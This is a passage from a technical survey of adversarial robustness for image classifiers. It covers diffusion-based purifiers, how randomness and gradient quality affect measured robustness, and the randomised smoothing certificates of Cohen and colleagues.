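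The same experiments cast doubt on whether attacks designed specially for diffusion purifiers are stronger than the standard attack. With corrected gradients, DiffAttack and the standard attack both reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 39.45% under majority vote. DiffHammer reduced it to 38.28%, a difference of only three images out of 256. On ImageNet with DeiT-S, DiffAttack did worse than the standard attack, reducing robust accuracy to 42.21%, compared with 32.81% for the standard attack.

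Kassis and colleagues explain this with a theorem. The denoiser is a neural network whose output depends on the attacked image, so an attacker can use gradients through the whole system to steer the denoising as well as to fool the classifier afterwards. This undermines the usual argument for purification, which is that the diffusion model moves every input towards natural images, so an attack has no lasting effect. The theorem doesn't determine how far an attacker can steer the denoising within a given budget, so the evidence that this matters comes from the experiments.

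### Training the purifier on attacked images

Besides lowering the estimate of DiffPure's robustness, Li and colleagues proposed a successor, the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM). DiffPure uses a diffusion model trained on clean images and assumes that adding noise makes attacked images look like noisy clean ones. ADBM drops this assumption and trains the model to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones.

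The training begins with an existing diffusion model. For a clean image x and an attack a, the network's input at step t is

√α_t · x + √(1−α_t) · ε + c_t · a

The first two terms are the usual noisy image. The last contains a share c_t of the attack, given by

c_t = α_T · (1−α_t) / ( √α_t · (1−α_T) )

where T is the step at which denoising starts. For T = 100, c_t is about 0.95 at the start, which is what remains of the attack after the usual shrinking of the image. It is about 0.26 at step 50 and zero at the end. The network thus learns to remove the attack gradually, along with the noise.

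A short PGD run against the purifier and classifier together generates the training attacks, and the classifier stays unchanged. The additional training takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training. Li and colleagues found that a purifier trained for one classifier also worked for others, so a new classifier may not need a new purifier.

ADBM and DiffPure were compared under exact gradients, with five deterministic denoising steps for both and one purification judged per image. ADBM's ℓ∞ robust accuracy was 47.7% and DiffPure's was 42.2%, each varying by about two points. Their standard accuracy was almost the same, at 91.9% and 92.5% respectively. ADBM's improvement is real but modest, and it doesn't address the resubmission problem.

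Li and colleagues also proved that, after ADBM denoises an image in a single step, the expected squared distance to the clean image is at most a constant times the training loss. If the loss were zero, ADBM would restore the image perfectly. The bound for DiffPure could never guarantee this. In practice, ADBM's loss can't reach zero because different clean images can lead to the same noisy one. An attack unlike those in training may also cause a larger error.

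Their results for other types of attack are more favourable to purification. The table compares both purifiers with a WideResNet-70-16 adversarially trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The ℓ2 budget is twice the usual one.

| Defence | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ1 12 | ℓ2 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% | 36.06% |
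| DiffPure, five steps | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| ADBM, five steps | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 53.5% |

Nie and colleagues had claimed that purification works better than adversarial training against attacks that the defence was not designed for, and this still held when the attacks used stronger gradients. The purifiers are much less robust than adversarially trained models to the attack those models were trained against, but much more robust to the other two.

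Purification also held up well against attackers who could not compute gradients and didn't know about the purifier. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that only query the system and one that reuses adversarial images made against an undefended classifier. Average accuracy was 92.20% for DiffPure, 93.21% for ADBM and 81.38% for the best adversarially trained network. These figures don't apply to an attacker who has a copy of the system. Under exact-gradient attacks on SVHN, DiffPure's accuracy was only about 40%.

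### Purifiers proposed since then

Papers on several later purifiers reported around 90% robust accuracy, but at least two of those results came from attacks that used incomplete gradients. MimicDiffusion generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was 92.67% on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. Kassis and colleagues included the missing part of the gradient and measured 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purifications and 2.73% in the worst case.

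CLIPure had a similar problem. It adjusts an image step by step using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. In *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), AutoAttack with complete gradients reduced the accuracy of CLIPure's two versions from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%.

TARO, the purifier that Wesego and Rooshenas themselves proposed, also adjusts the image in steps. At each step it adds noise to the current image at two or more levels and denoises each version. The estimate c from the high noise level contains less of the attack but has lost detail, while the estimate f from the low level keeps more of both. With two levels, TARO moves the image towards

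c + γ · (f − c)

When γ = 1, the target is f. ℓ∞ robustness was highest at γ = 1.5, which exaggerates the detail that f has and c lacks. At γ = 3, robust accuracy fell to 55.79%.

TARO's main results on CIFAR-10 are robust accuracies of 88.27% with two noise levels and 88.57% with three. In that test, the PGD attack averaged its gradients over 20 draws, and the defence also averaged over 20. However, the attack used the gradient of a single adjustment step to approximate the gradient through all of them. With full gradients, on 128 images, robust accuracy with two noise levels was 71.09%. Even that may be too high, because this test also used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found weaker than PGD against DiffPure.

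Another version of TARO adds a model that has learned what attacks usually look like. It scored 87.50% in the full-gradient test and 90.10% under DiffBreak's perceptual attack, which reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. The perceptual test covered only 64 images, repeated three times. Training the added model also requires examples of attacks, and part of purification's original appeal was that it didn't need them.

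*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of generative model, which hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Small attacks make these reconstructions much worse, so the purifier adjusts the image until the model can reconstruct it well. Without additional training, the strongest version had a robust accuracy of 50.57% on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. Fine-tuning the model with the classifier's loss raised this to 62.13%, with a standard accuracy of 93.11%.

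This test followed the protocol of Li and colleagues, with exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step. The fine-tuned version scored 75.83% under AutoAttack, and Dou and colleagues compared that figure with the best adversarial training result, 63.35%. Its score under PGD, 62.13%, is the better figure to compare because PGD was the stronger attack on their purifier. The two approaches are then about equally robust, although the adversarially trained network had used a million additional images.

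There is also reason to doubt the 62.13%. In the published algorithm, each purification step raises or lowers every pixel value by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of a gradient. Almost any tiny change to the image leaves that sign the same, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Even an exact gradient therefore doesn't show the attacker how a slightly different image would change the purifier's output. BPDA has the same weakness and had overestimated GDMP's robustness by about 50 points.

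The figures for TARO and AMRM-Pure come from the groups that designed them. Dou and colleagues include ADBM in their comparison, but its numbers match those of Li and colleagues, so they are not an independent test.

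## What the randomness contributes

Under the stronger attacks, DiffPure still classified a little under half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly when it purified each image once. Some of this robustness may come from the purifier weakening the attack, and some from the attacker being unable to predict the noise. Researchers have separated these two effects by running attacks in which the attacker knows the noise.

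### Holding the noise fixed

Fixing a defence's random choices began as advice to testers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing these choices first and checking that the attack succeeds, then slowly restoring the randomness. An attack that fails even with fixed noise is probably faulty.

Let ξ be all the random numbers used in one purification. With 100 noising steps and 100 denoising steps, ξ contains the noise for all 200. Once ξ is fixed, the purifier f_ξ always returns the same output for the same image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu Yuezhang and Wei set the random seed before every draw, using a different seed for each image and purification step. The noise therefore varies between images, but every attack step on an image uses the same noise as the final test. PGD then attacks the same function that will classify the result,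 so it does not need to average over random draws.

A version of DiffPure with discrete steps was tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an attack budget of 8/255 and exact gradients. The ImageNet test used 200 images, a budget of 4/255 and BPDA, which approximates gradients, because exact gradients took too much computation.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, noise unpredictable | The same, gradients averaged over 15 draws | Robust accuracy, noise fixed and known |
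|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Fixing the noise hardly changed standard accuracy, which was about 86% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on ImageNet. Liu Yuezhang and Wei call the robustness in the last column "bona fide" and the rest the "randomness residual".

The residual depends on both the purifier and the attack, and their attack on the random version was fairly weak. Each step covered only about a thirtieth of the budget, and the finished perturbations averaged 1.077 in ℓ2 length, although the budget allows up to 1.74. A second group, discussed below, used larger steps and measured 47.27% on a similar purifier with unpredictable noise. The 48-point fall on CIFAR-10 therefore overstates what randomness contributes. On ImageNet, the 29.5% may be too high because BPDA is unreliable against purifiers with many steps.

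An earlier fixed-noise test led to the opposite conclusion. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues measured 88% robust accuracy for DiffPure with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between three fixed patterns matched the result with fresh noise. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising. But 88% is almost DiffPure's standard accuracy, so their attack barely worked on the random version and may have been too weak for the fixed one as well. They also described the initial noise as DiffPure's only random part, but its denoising steps add noise too, so their fixed version may not have been fully deterministic.

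Fixed noise makes other checks possible. Lucas and colleagues search the space around an image point by point, in small slices of one to six dimensions. If this search finds adversarial images that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading. They demonstrated the check on a deterministic defence that others had already broken. The search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable within these slices, compared with 63% for a single run of PGD.

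### Purified images move away from the original

Liu Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean ones, contrary to the usual explanation that it brings them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance to the clean image rose from 1.077 before purification to 3.641 after it, and the largest change to any pixel value grew about tenfold. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7.

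Random noise of length 1.0 had almost the same effect as the attack, leaving the purified image 3.6 away from the original, so the attack was not responsible for the increase in distance. The purifier reduced the distance only when the initial change was much larger, for example from 16.1 to 9.3. DiffPure replaces fine detail with generated detail, and when the perturbation is small, this replacement changes the image more than the perturbation did.

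A weaker version of the explanation is that purification makes images as a group look more like clean ones, in line with DiffPure's first theorem. Liu Yuezhang and Wei measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features a neural network extracts from them. Purification reduced the FID, but the reduction did not predict robustness. For a purifier that denoises without first adding noise, going from 20 steps to 150 worsened the FID from 0.150 to 0.201, while robust accuracy with fixed noise rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

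Another test used a set of slightly altered versions of one image, which lay on average 1.004 from their centre. After all of them were purified with the same noise, they lay on average 0.241 from their new centre. When a single image was purified repeatedly with different noise each time, the purified copies lay on average 3.282 from their centre. Fresh noise contributed about 170 times as much variance to the output as the small changes to the input did.

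In the two-peak example of Langevin sampling, two walks with the same noise moved closer together. Similarly, when the noise is fixed, purification moves a clean image and its attacked version a long way from the original, but in nearly the same direction, so they end up close together. If the classifier labels the purified clean image correctly, it will probably give the purified attacked image the same label.

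### The compression rate

Liu Yuezhang and Wei measure this effect by the compression rate. For a clean image x and a small perturbation η, it is

CR = ‖ f_ξ(x + η) − f_ξ(x) ‖ / ‖η‖

A rate of 0.25 means the purifier shrinks the difference to a quarter of its original length. The rate is an average over random perturbations about as large as the attack budget, and computing it requires no gradients.

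The table lists three ways of using the same diffusion model on CIFAR-10, starting with the weakest compression, and compares this average with robust accuracy under fixed noise. "Random" is the usual DiffPure procedure. "Denoising only" skips the initial noising, and "deterministic" adds noise at the start but not during denoising.

| Compression rate | Procedure | Steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
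| 0.641 | Deterministic | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.552 | Random | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.499 | Deterministic | 20 | 0.4% |
| 0.461 | Denoising only | 10 | 0.6% |
| 0.420 | Random | 20 | 1.0% |
| 0.364 | Deterministic | 50 | 2.2% |
| 0.355 | Denoising only | 20 | 3.5% |
| 0.299 | Random | 50 | 8.6% |
| 0.281 | Deterministic | 100 | 10.9% |
| 0.248 | Denoising only | 50 | 18.5% |
| 0.241 | Deterministic | 150 | 15.6% |
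| 0.231 | Random | 100 | 23.7% |
| 0.201 | Random | 150 | 35.3% |
| 0.195 | Denoising only | 100 | 34.9% |
| 0.177 | Denoising only | 150 | 43.0% |

Robustness is higher at lower rates, and all three procedures lie close to a single S-shaped curve that is steepest around a rate of 0.2. This is probably because compression works like a smaller attack budget. At a rate of 0.231, an attack of 8/255 reaches the classifier as a change of about 1.8/255. Robust accuracy should then be roughly the share of purified clean images that would withstand a direct attack of that size.

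Liu Yuezhang and Wei used this to predict robustness from the compression rate and the undefended classifier's sensitivity. At 100 steps, they predicted 26.0% for random denoising (measured: 23.7%), 40.9% for denoising only (34.9%) and 10.6% for deterministic denoising (10.9%). An attacker can choose a direction that shrinks less than average, which may explain why two predictions were too high. On ImageNet, the prediction for a comparable purifier was 42.2%, well above the 29.5% they had measured with fixed noise, although differences in standard accuracy suggest the two setups were not identical.

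The compression comes from the denoising. The initial noising adds the same noise to both versions of the image and shrinks their difference by only about 5%. To see why denoising shrinks it further, suppose that images follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in some direction. A step of size h along the score multiplies any difference in that direction by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.01, the factor is 0.99 for σ = 1 and 0.75 for σ = 0.2. After ten steps, 90% of the difference remains for σ = 1 and 6% for σ = 0.2. Natural images vary a lot in a few directions, such as those that change the shape of an object, and very little in most others. Denoising therefore removes most of a random pattern but keeps changes that resemble real differences between images. If an attacker finds a change of that kind, purification removes much less of it.

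### Averaged attacks as transfer attacks

If the attacker can't predict the noise, they prepare an image using different noise draws from the one the defender uses to purify it. Liu Yuezhang and Wei therefore consider even expectation over transformation (EOT) a transfer attack, meaning an attack made on one system and used on another. EOT attacks the average over all draws, but the defender purifies the image with one particular draw.

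They measured the correlation between the directions of the resulting perturbations, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Attacks on the same image under two different fixed noises had an average correlation of 0.08. The correlation between an EOT attack and the attack made with the test noise was 0.17. When they attacked images under one fixed noise and tested them under another, robust accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, somewhat above the results for unpredictable noise. The randomness residual shrank as the correlation with the fixed-noise attack rose. However, none of their attacks had a correlation between 0.2 and 1, so the shape of the relationship in that range is unknown.

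Experiments on the undefended classifier also cast doubt on Szegedy and colleagues' view that adversarial images lie in small pockets. Liu Yuezhang and Wei gradually turned a random perturbation towards an adversarial one of the same length. Accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped sharply, as it would if adversarial images filled one broad, continuous region around the adversarial direction. Small Gaussian noise is unlikely to push an image out of such a region. On this account, randomness helps by changing which direction is adversarial from one purification to the next.

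Attacks can still transfer when the correlation between directions is low. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made adversarial images through one diffusion purifier, averaging over its noise, and tried them on other purifiers in front of the same classifier. The targets included diffusion models, simple filters and image compression. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at a budget of 4/255, without access to the target purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that switching at random between defences gives little protection if the defences share weaknesses.

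### Randomness as the main source of robustness

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Yiming Liu, Kezhao Liu and colleagues also fixed the noise but interpreted the result differently. They varied how much of the noise the attacker knew, using 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and exact gradients.

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
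| Initial noising only | 45.41% |
| Denoising only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Knowing only the initial noise helped the attacker very little. Yiming Liu and colleagues see this as evidence against the common view that the initial noise protects the classifier by masking the attack. When denoising was deterministic, leaving the initial noise as the only random part, knowing it removed almost all the robustness. They conclude that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly by "evading" the most effective attack direction, and that the purifiers can be poor at removing perturbations.

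They also argue that this evasion is real protection. In one test, the attacker knew that the purifier would use one of 128 sets of noise and followed the average gradient over all of them. The classifier's loss rose much less than when the attacker knew the exact set. They infer that no single direction works for every set. But the test used only one gradient step on 128 images, and an attack with many steps might find a perturbation that works better across the sets.

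Adding an extra random correction at each denoising step raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered its standard accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%, the same trade-off as with random image transformations. Nguyen and colleagues also rely on extra randomness, adding noise during both noising and denoising because they expect it to mislead attackers who use estimates from the diffusion model.

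### Training the model to need less randomness

Yiming Liu and colleagues' main proposal, adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), instead teaches the diffusion model to remove attacks, so that the defense depends less on the attacker not knowing the noise. Training alternates between two steps. The first keeps the diffusion model fixed and looks for a perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel the denoised image. The second updates the diffusion model so that it restores the clean image despite that perturbation.

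Diffusion models expect Gaussian noise, and an adversarial pattern has a different distribution of values. ADDT therefore keeps only the order of the values. It draws as many Gaussian numbers as there are values in the perturbation and replaces the largest value with the largest number, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. For example, with the draws −1.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the perturbation (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.9, −1.1, 0.3). If a is the result, the training input is

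x_t = √α·x + √(1−α) · ( √(1−λ²)·ε + λ·a )

where ε is ordinary noise and λ sets the share of the adversarial pattern. At step 100, λ is about 0.09, so the pattern supplies less than 1% of the noise's variance.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a stronger attack with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step.

| Purifier | Before ADDT | After ADDT |
|---|---|---|
| Random denoising, numbered steps | 41.02% | 46.19% |
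| Deterministic denoising | 36.23% | 41.11% |
| DiffPure | 48.93% | 55.76% |

Standard accuracy changed by less than one point in the main tests. The same amount of extra training on clean images brought no gain, so the improvement came from the adversarial patterns. A model trained with one classifier also helped protect other classifiers. On ImageNet, however, robust accuracy rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%.

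Robust accuracy also improved when the attacker knew all the noise, which is the best evidence that ADDT makes the purifier itself better at removing attacks. The rank-based replacement mattered less for robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Training on ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations instead gave slightly higher ℓ∞ robustness but lower ℓ2 robustness, and it made the model's generated images much worse.

### Averaging the noise away

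Another approach is to define the defended classifier as the average over all noise draws, as Hill and colleagues did for Langevin sampling. EOT then attacks this classifier directly, so the objection that it is only a transfer attack no longer applies.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tested averaged purifiers with exact gradients on 510 CIFAR-10 images. They approximated the average with 50 purifications per image and compared it with a single purification of the same adversarial images.

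| Purifier | Standard, 1 purification | Standard, average of 50 | Robust, 1 purification | Robust, average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.00% | 93.33% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Diffusion model with numbered steps | 85.69% | 92.94% | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based model, 1,500 Langevin steps | 72.16% | 85.69% | 7.84% | 6.08% |

Averaging, like a majority vote, makes the more common outcome for each image more certain. It lowered robust accuracy slightly at 8/255, but raised DiffPure's from 70.00% to 77.65% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where most purifications succeed.

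For the purifier with numbered steps, the averaged result of 35.29% is well above the 16.80% and 23.7% that the other two groups measured for similar purifiers with one known noise draw. The tests used different images and attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap still suggests that noise can provide robustness even when none of it is secret, as long as the defence combines many draws. Similarly, Lucas and colleagues found that once randomised smoothing combined about five noisy copies of each image, PGD was equally successful against fixed and fresh noise. They attributed the robustness to combining predictions.

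The energy-based purifier did far worse. Hill and colleagues had reported 54.90% accuracy under BPDA. The new test, which Hill co-authored, used a retrained model with smoother activation functions. This model still scored 49.80% under BPDA but only 6.08% under exact gradients, so the drop came mostly from the better gradients. Exact gradients evidently worked despite the chaos in the Langevin chains. The low accuracy also fits the compression account, because chaotic chains magnify small differences between images instead of shrinking them.

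### When unpredictable noise is real protection

Both fixed-noise studies find that an attacker who knows the noise does much better. Liu Yuezhang and Wei call the difference gradient masking, an obstacle that makes a weak defence look strong, while Yiming Liu and colleagues count it as robustness, provided that the attacker really cannot know the noise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) supports the sceptical view, concluding more generally from its attacks that defences without a principled use of randomness "rarely benefit from its addition".

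Part of the difference was clearly a measurement problem. For purifiers with numbered steps, measured robustness fell from 71.9% without averaging to 41.02% under the attack with 200 steps and 20 draws. The remaining gap between 41.02% and 16.80% is harder to attribute to measurement. If inaccurate averages were the only cause, more draws should close it, but Li and colleagues found that going from 20 to 40 draws made almost no difference for DiffPure. An attacker who must choose one image for many possible purifiers has a harder task than one who knows which purifier will run. A better search method could still narrow the gap.

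The robust accuracy to expect in a deployment therefore depends on what the attacker can know and how often they can try. If the purifier runs on the attacker's own device, or uses a fixed seed that might leak, the fixed-noise results apply, and a standard diffusion purifier has only about 17% to 24% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yiming Liu and colleagues note that an attacker can work out the noise from the initial state of the random number generator alone.

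Randomness helps most when a server draws secret noise from a secure generator and allows each attacker only one attempt. The single-purification results of roughly 40% to 50% apply to this case. If attackers can resubmit an image, fresh noise gives them more chances, and Lucas and colleagues recommend a deterministic version. But they note that randomness hinders attackers who have no copy of the model and must learn from its outputs, so a fixed seed could make those attacks easier. They do not establish how much an attacker gains from knowing the seed.

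Averaging many purifications suits a service that must give consistent answers, cannot rely on secrecy, and can handle the extra computation.

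## Randomised smoothing and the first denoisers with a guarantee

Averaging over many noise draws can also provide a mathematical guarantee. With Gaussian noise, randomised smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius around each image within which the prediction stays the same. This requires a classifier that recognises noisy images, which researchers at first obtained mainly by retraining. In 2020 they instead placed a trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, making randomised smoothing a form of purification.

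### From differential privacy to an exact radius

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first guarantee of this kind. Differential privacy is a framework for publishing results computed from a database without revealing much about any single record. A random procedure A has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two slightly different databases d and d′ and any set S of outputs

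P( A(d) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( A(d′) ∈ S ) + δ

Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixel values as the records. If a classifier with built-in noise satisfies the inequality, a small change to the image can shift its average class scores only slightly. The top label is then safe if its average score exceeds

e^(2ε) · (score of the runner-up) + (1 + e^ε) · δ

Their system, PixelDP, can add the noise to the image itself or to an early layer of the network. For ImageNet, they added the noise inside an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed the autoencoder in front of the existing Inception-v3 classifier. This resembles a purifier, except that they also fine-tuned the classifier for 20,000 steps. PixelDP had a certified accuracy of 60% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, and its standard accuracy was 8.5 points below the undefended network's. No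 earlier guarantee had worked for such a large network, although the radius is only a fifth of the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10.

Bai Li and colleagues soon proved a larger radius with tools from information theory. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that the same information can support. Let f be any classifier, and let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

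g(x) = the label that f(x + σ·z) is most likely to return

Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that g gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The radius grows with the amount of noise and with how consistently the classifier labels the noisy copies.

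The new formula certifies a much larger radius than the first, which was derived from differential privacy. If 80% of the noisy copies get the top label and 20% get the runner-up, the first formula certifies a radius of about 0.24σ and the new one certifies 0.84σ.

### Why the guarantee holds for any classifier

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it. An attack a moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. Suppose f labels 90% of the copies of a clean image "dog". The share that keeps this label after the move depends on where f's boundaries lie, which nobody can map for a large network. The proof therefore derives the worst boundaries that f could have.

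It does so with an argument based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. For any point u, the probability density after the move, divided by the density before it, is

exp( a·(u − x)/σ² − ‖a‖²/(2σ²) )

Where this ratio is low, noisy copies are much less common after the attack than before it. The most fragile classifier is the one whose "dog" region consists of the points with the lowest ratios, because those points lose the largest share of their probability when the cloud moves. Any other region that contains 90% of the copies before the attack contains at least as many after it as this region does. The ratio depends only on how far u lies in the direction of the attack, so the worst "dog" region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to a.

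This leaves a problem in one dimension. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the attack brings the centre ‖a‖/σ standard deviations closer. The probability of "dog" after the attack is therefore at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖a‖/σ )

By the same reasoning, the probability of any other label is at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖a‖/σ )

"Dog" stays ahead as long as the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, which holds when ‖a‖ < R. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, an attack of length 0.5 leaves "dog" with at least 61% of the copies. At length 0.64, its share could fall to half.

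The argument uses no property of f except the two probabilities, so f can be a network of any size. It can also be random, so the theorem covers a purifier with random steps followed by a classifier. The proof does not depend on gradients, so a better way of computing them cannot invalidate the result, as one did for DiffPure's measured robustness.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f, because for every attack longer than R, there is a classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed answer changes. But they also constructed a one-dimensional classifier for which the theorem certifies only a tiny radius, even though no attack of any size changes its smoothed answer.

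If f has two labels and a flat boundary, g is the same as f, and R is exactly the distance to the boundary. Smoothing then gives a certificate but no extra robustness, as in the toy problem of Gao and colleagues.

### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They certify an image in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
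2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true probability. The method of computing it ensures that p is too high in at most 0.1% of cases.
4. If p is greater than one half, return the candidate with the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The candidate label is chosen using separate copies because chance is likely to have inflated the winning label's share of the vote that selected it. The last step allows for all remaining votes going to a single rival, so p_B = 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues found that one rival usually gets most of them.

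Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "dog". The lower confidence bound on the share of "dog" labels is about 89.7%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, the certified radius is 0.5 · 1.265 ≈ 0.63. If only 50,200 copies had received the label "dog", the lower bound would have been 49.7%, and the procedure would have abstained even though "dog" was still the most common label.

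Now suppose that all 100,000 copies agree. This does not prove that p_A is 1, since a rare error may simply not have occurred. If the true probability were p, unanimous agreement would happen with probability p^100,000. Setting this equal to the allowed error of 0.001 gives

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993

and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.91. No image can get a radius above 3.81σ from 100,000 copies, however robust the classifier is. Extra copies help very little: a radius of 4σ would require about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ would require about 24 million.

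In use, a certificate applies to the image that the system receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the radius is 0.63 and the attacker's change is smaller than that, the clean original has the same smoothed label. That label may still be wrong, and certified accuracy counts only images whose smoothed label is correct.

The guarantee applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many copies. Cohen and colleagues point out that, even within the certified radius, an attacker might lower the top label's share to just above one half, which would often make a system with a limited number of copies abstain. The 0.1% error rate also assumes that the noise is independent of the image. An attacker who knew the random seed in advance could search for an image on which those draws produce the wrong vote, so the system needs fresh, unpredictable noise here too.

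### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on noisy images for each noise level. The table shows their certified accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is the standard accuracy.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
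| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers standard accuracy, because the classifier has to recognise objects in noisier pictures. The zeros appear where the radius exceeds the limit of 3.81σ. At σ = 0.25, for example, the largest possible radius is 0.95, so no image can be certified at 1.0.

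On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, with the best noise level chosen for each radius. Standard accuracy was 67% for the classifier used at the smallest radius and 44% for the one used at the two largest. No other method with a guarantee had worked on ImageNet at full resolution.

These figures are much lower than the robust accuracies in earlier sections. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench averaged 76.36% under AutoAttack, compared with a certified 43% here. The certified figure is lower partly because the smoothed classifier has lower standard accuracy and partly because the proof gives only a lower bound on robust accuracy.

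Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using one consumer graphics card. Predicting a label without certifying it requires far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. At σ = 0.25 and with the same number of copies, the system labelled 65% of the images correctly and abstained on 12%, mostly images it would have got wrong with more copies.

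### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius

The ℓ2 radii in these results are not comparable with budgets such as 8/255. If an attack changes each of d pixel values by at most r, its ℓ2 length is at most r·√d. An ℓ2 radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For CIFAR-10 this gives

0.5 / √3,072 = 0.5 / 55.4 = 0.0090 ≈ 2.3/255

The conversion becomes less favourable as images get larger:

| Image | Pixel values | ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | Usual ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 radius needed to cover it |
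|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

On CIFAR-10, the best classifier of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 14% at a radius of 1.5, so its certified accuracy is at most 14% at the radius of 1.74 needed to cover the 8/255 budget. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 does not even guarantee protection against changing every pixel value by one brightness level. Their largest noise level, σ = 1, cannot cover the 4/255 budget, because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81 with 100,000 noisy copies.

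### Why other kinds of noise do not help with ℓ∞

Dividing by √d looks wasteful, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that another kind of noise might give better guarantees for other types of budget. Uniform noise does so for ℓ1 attacks. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used it to certify 49% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 40% for the previous best method. For ℓ∞ attacks, three papers from the same month found strong limits.

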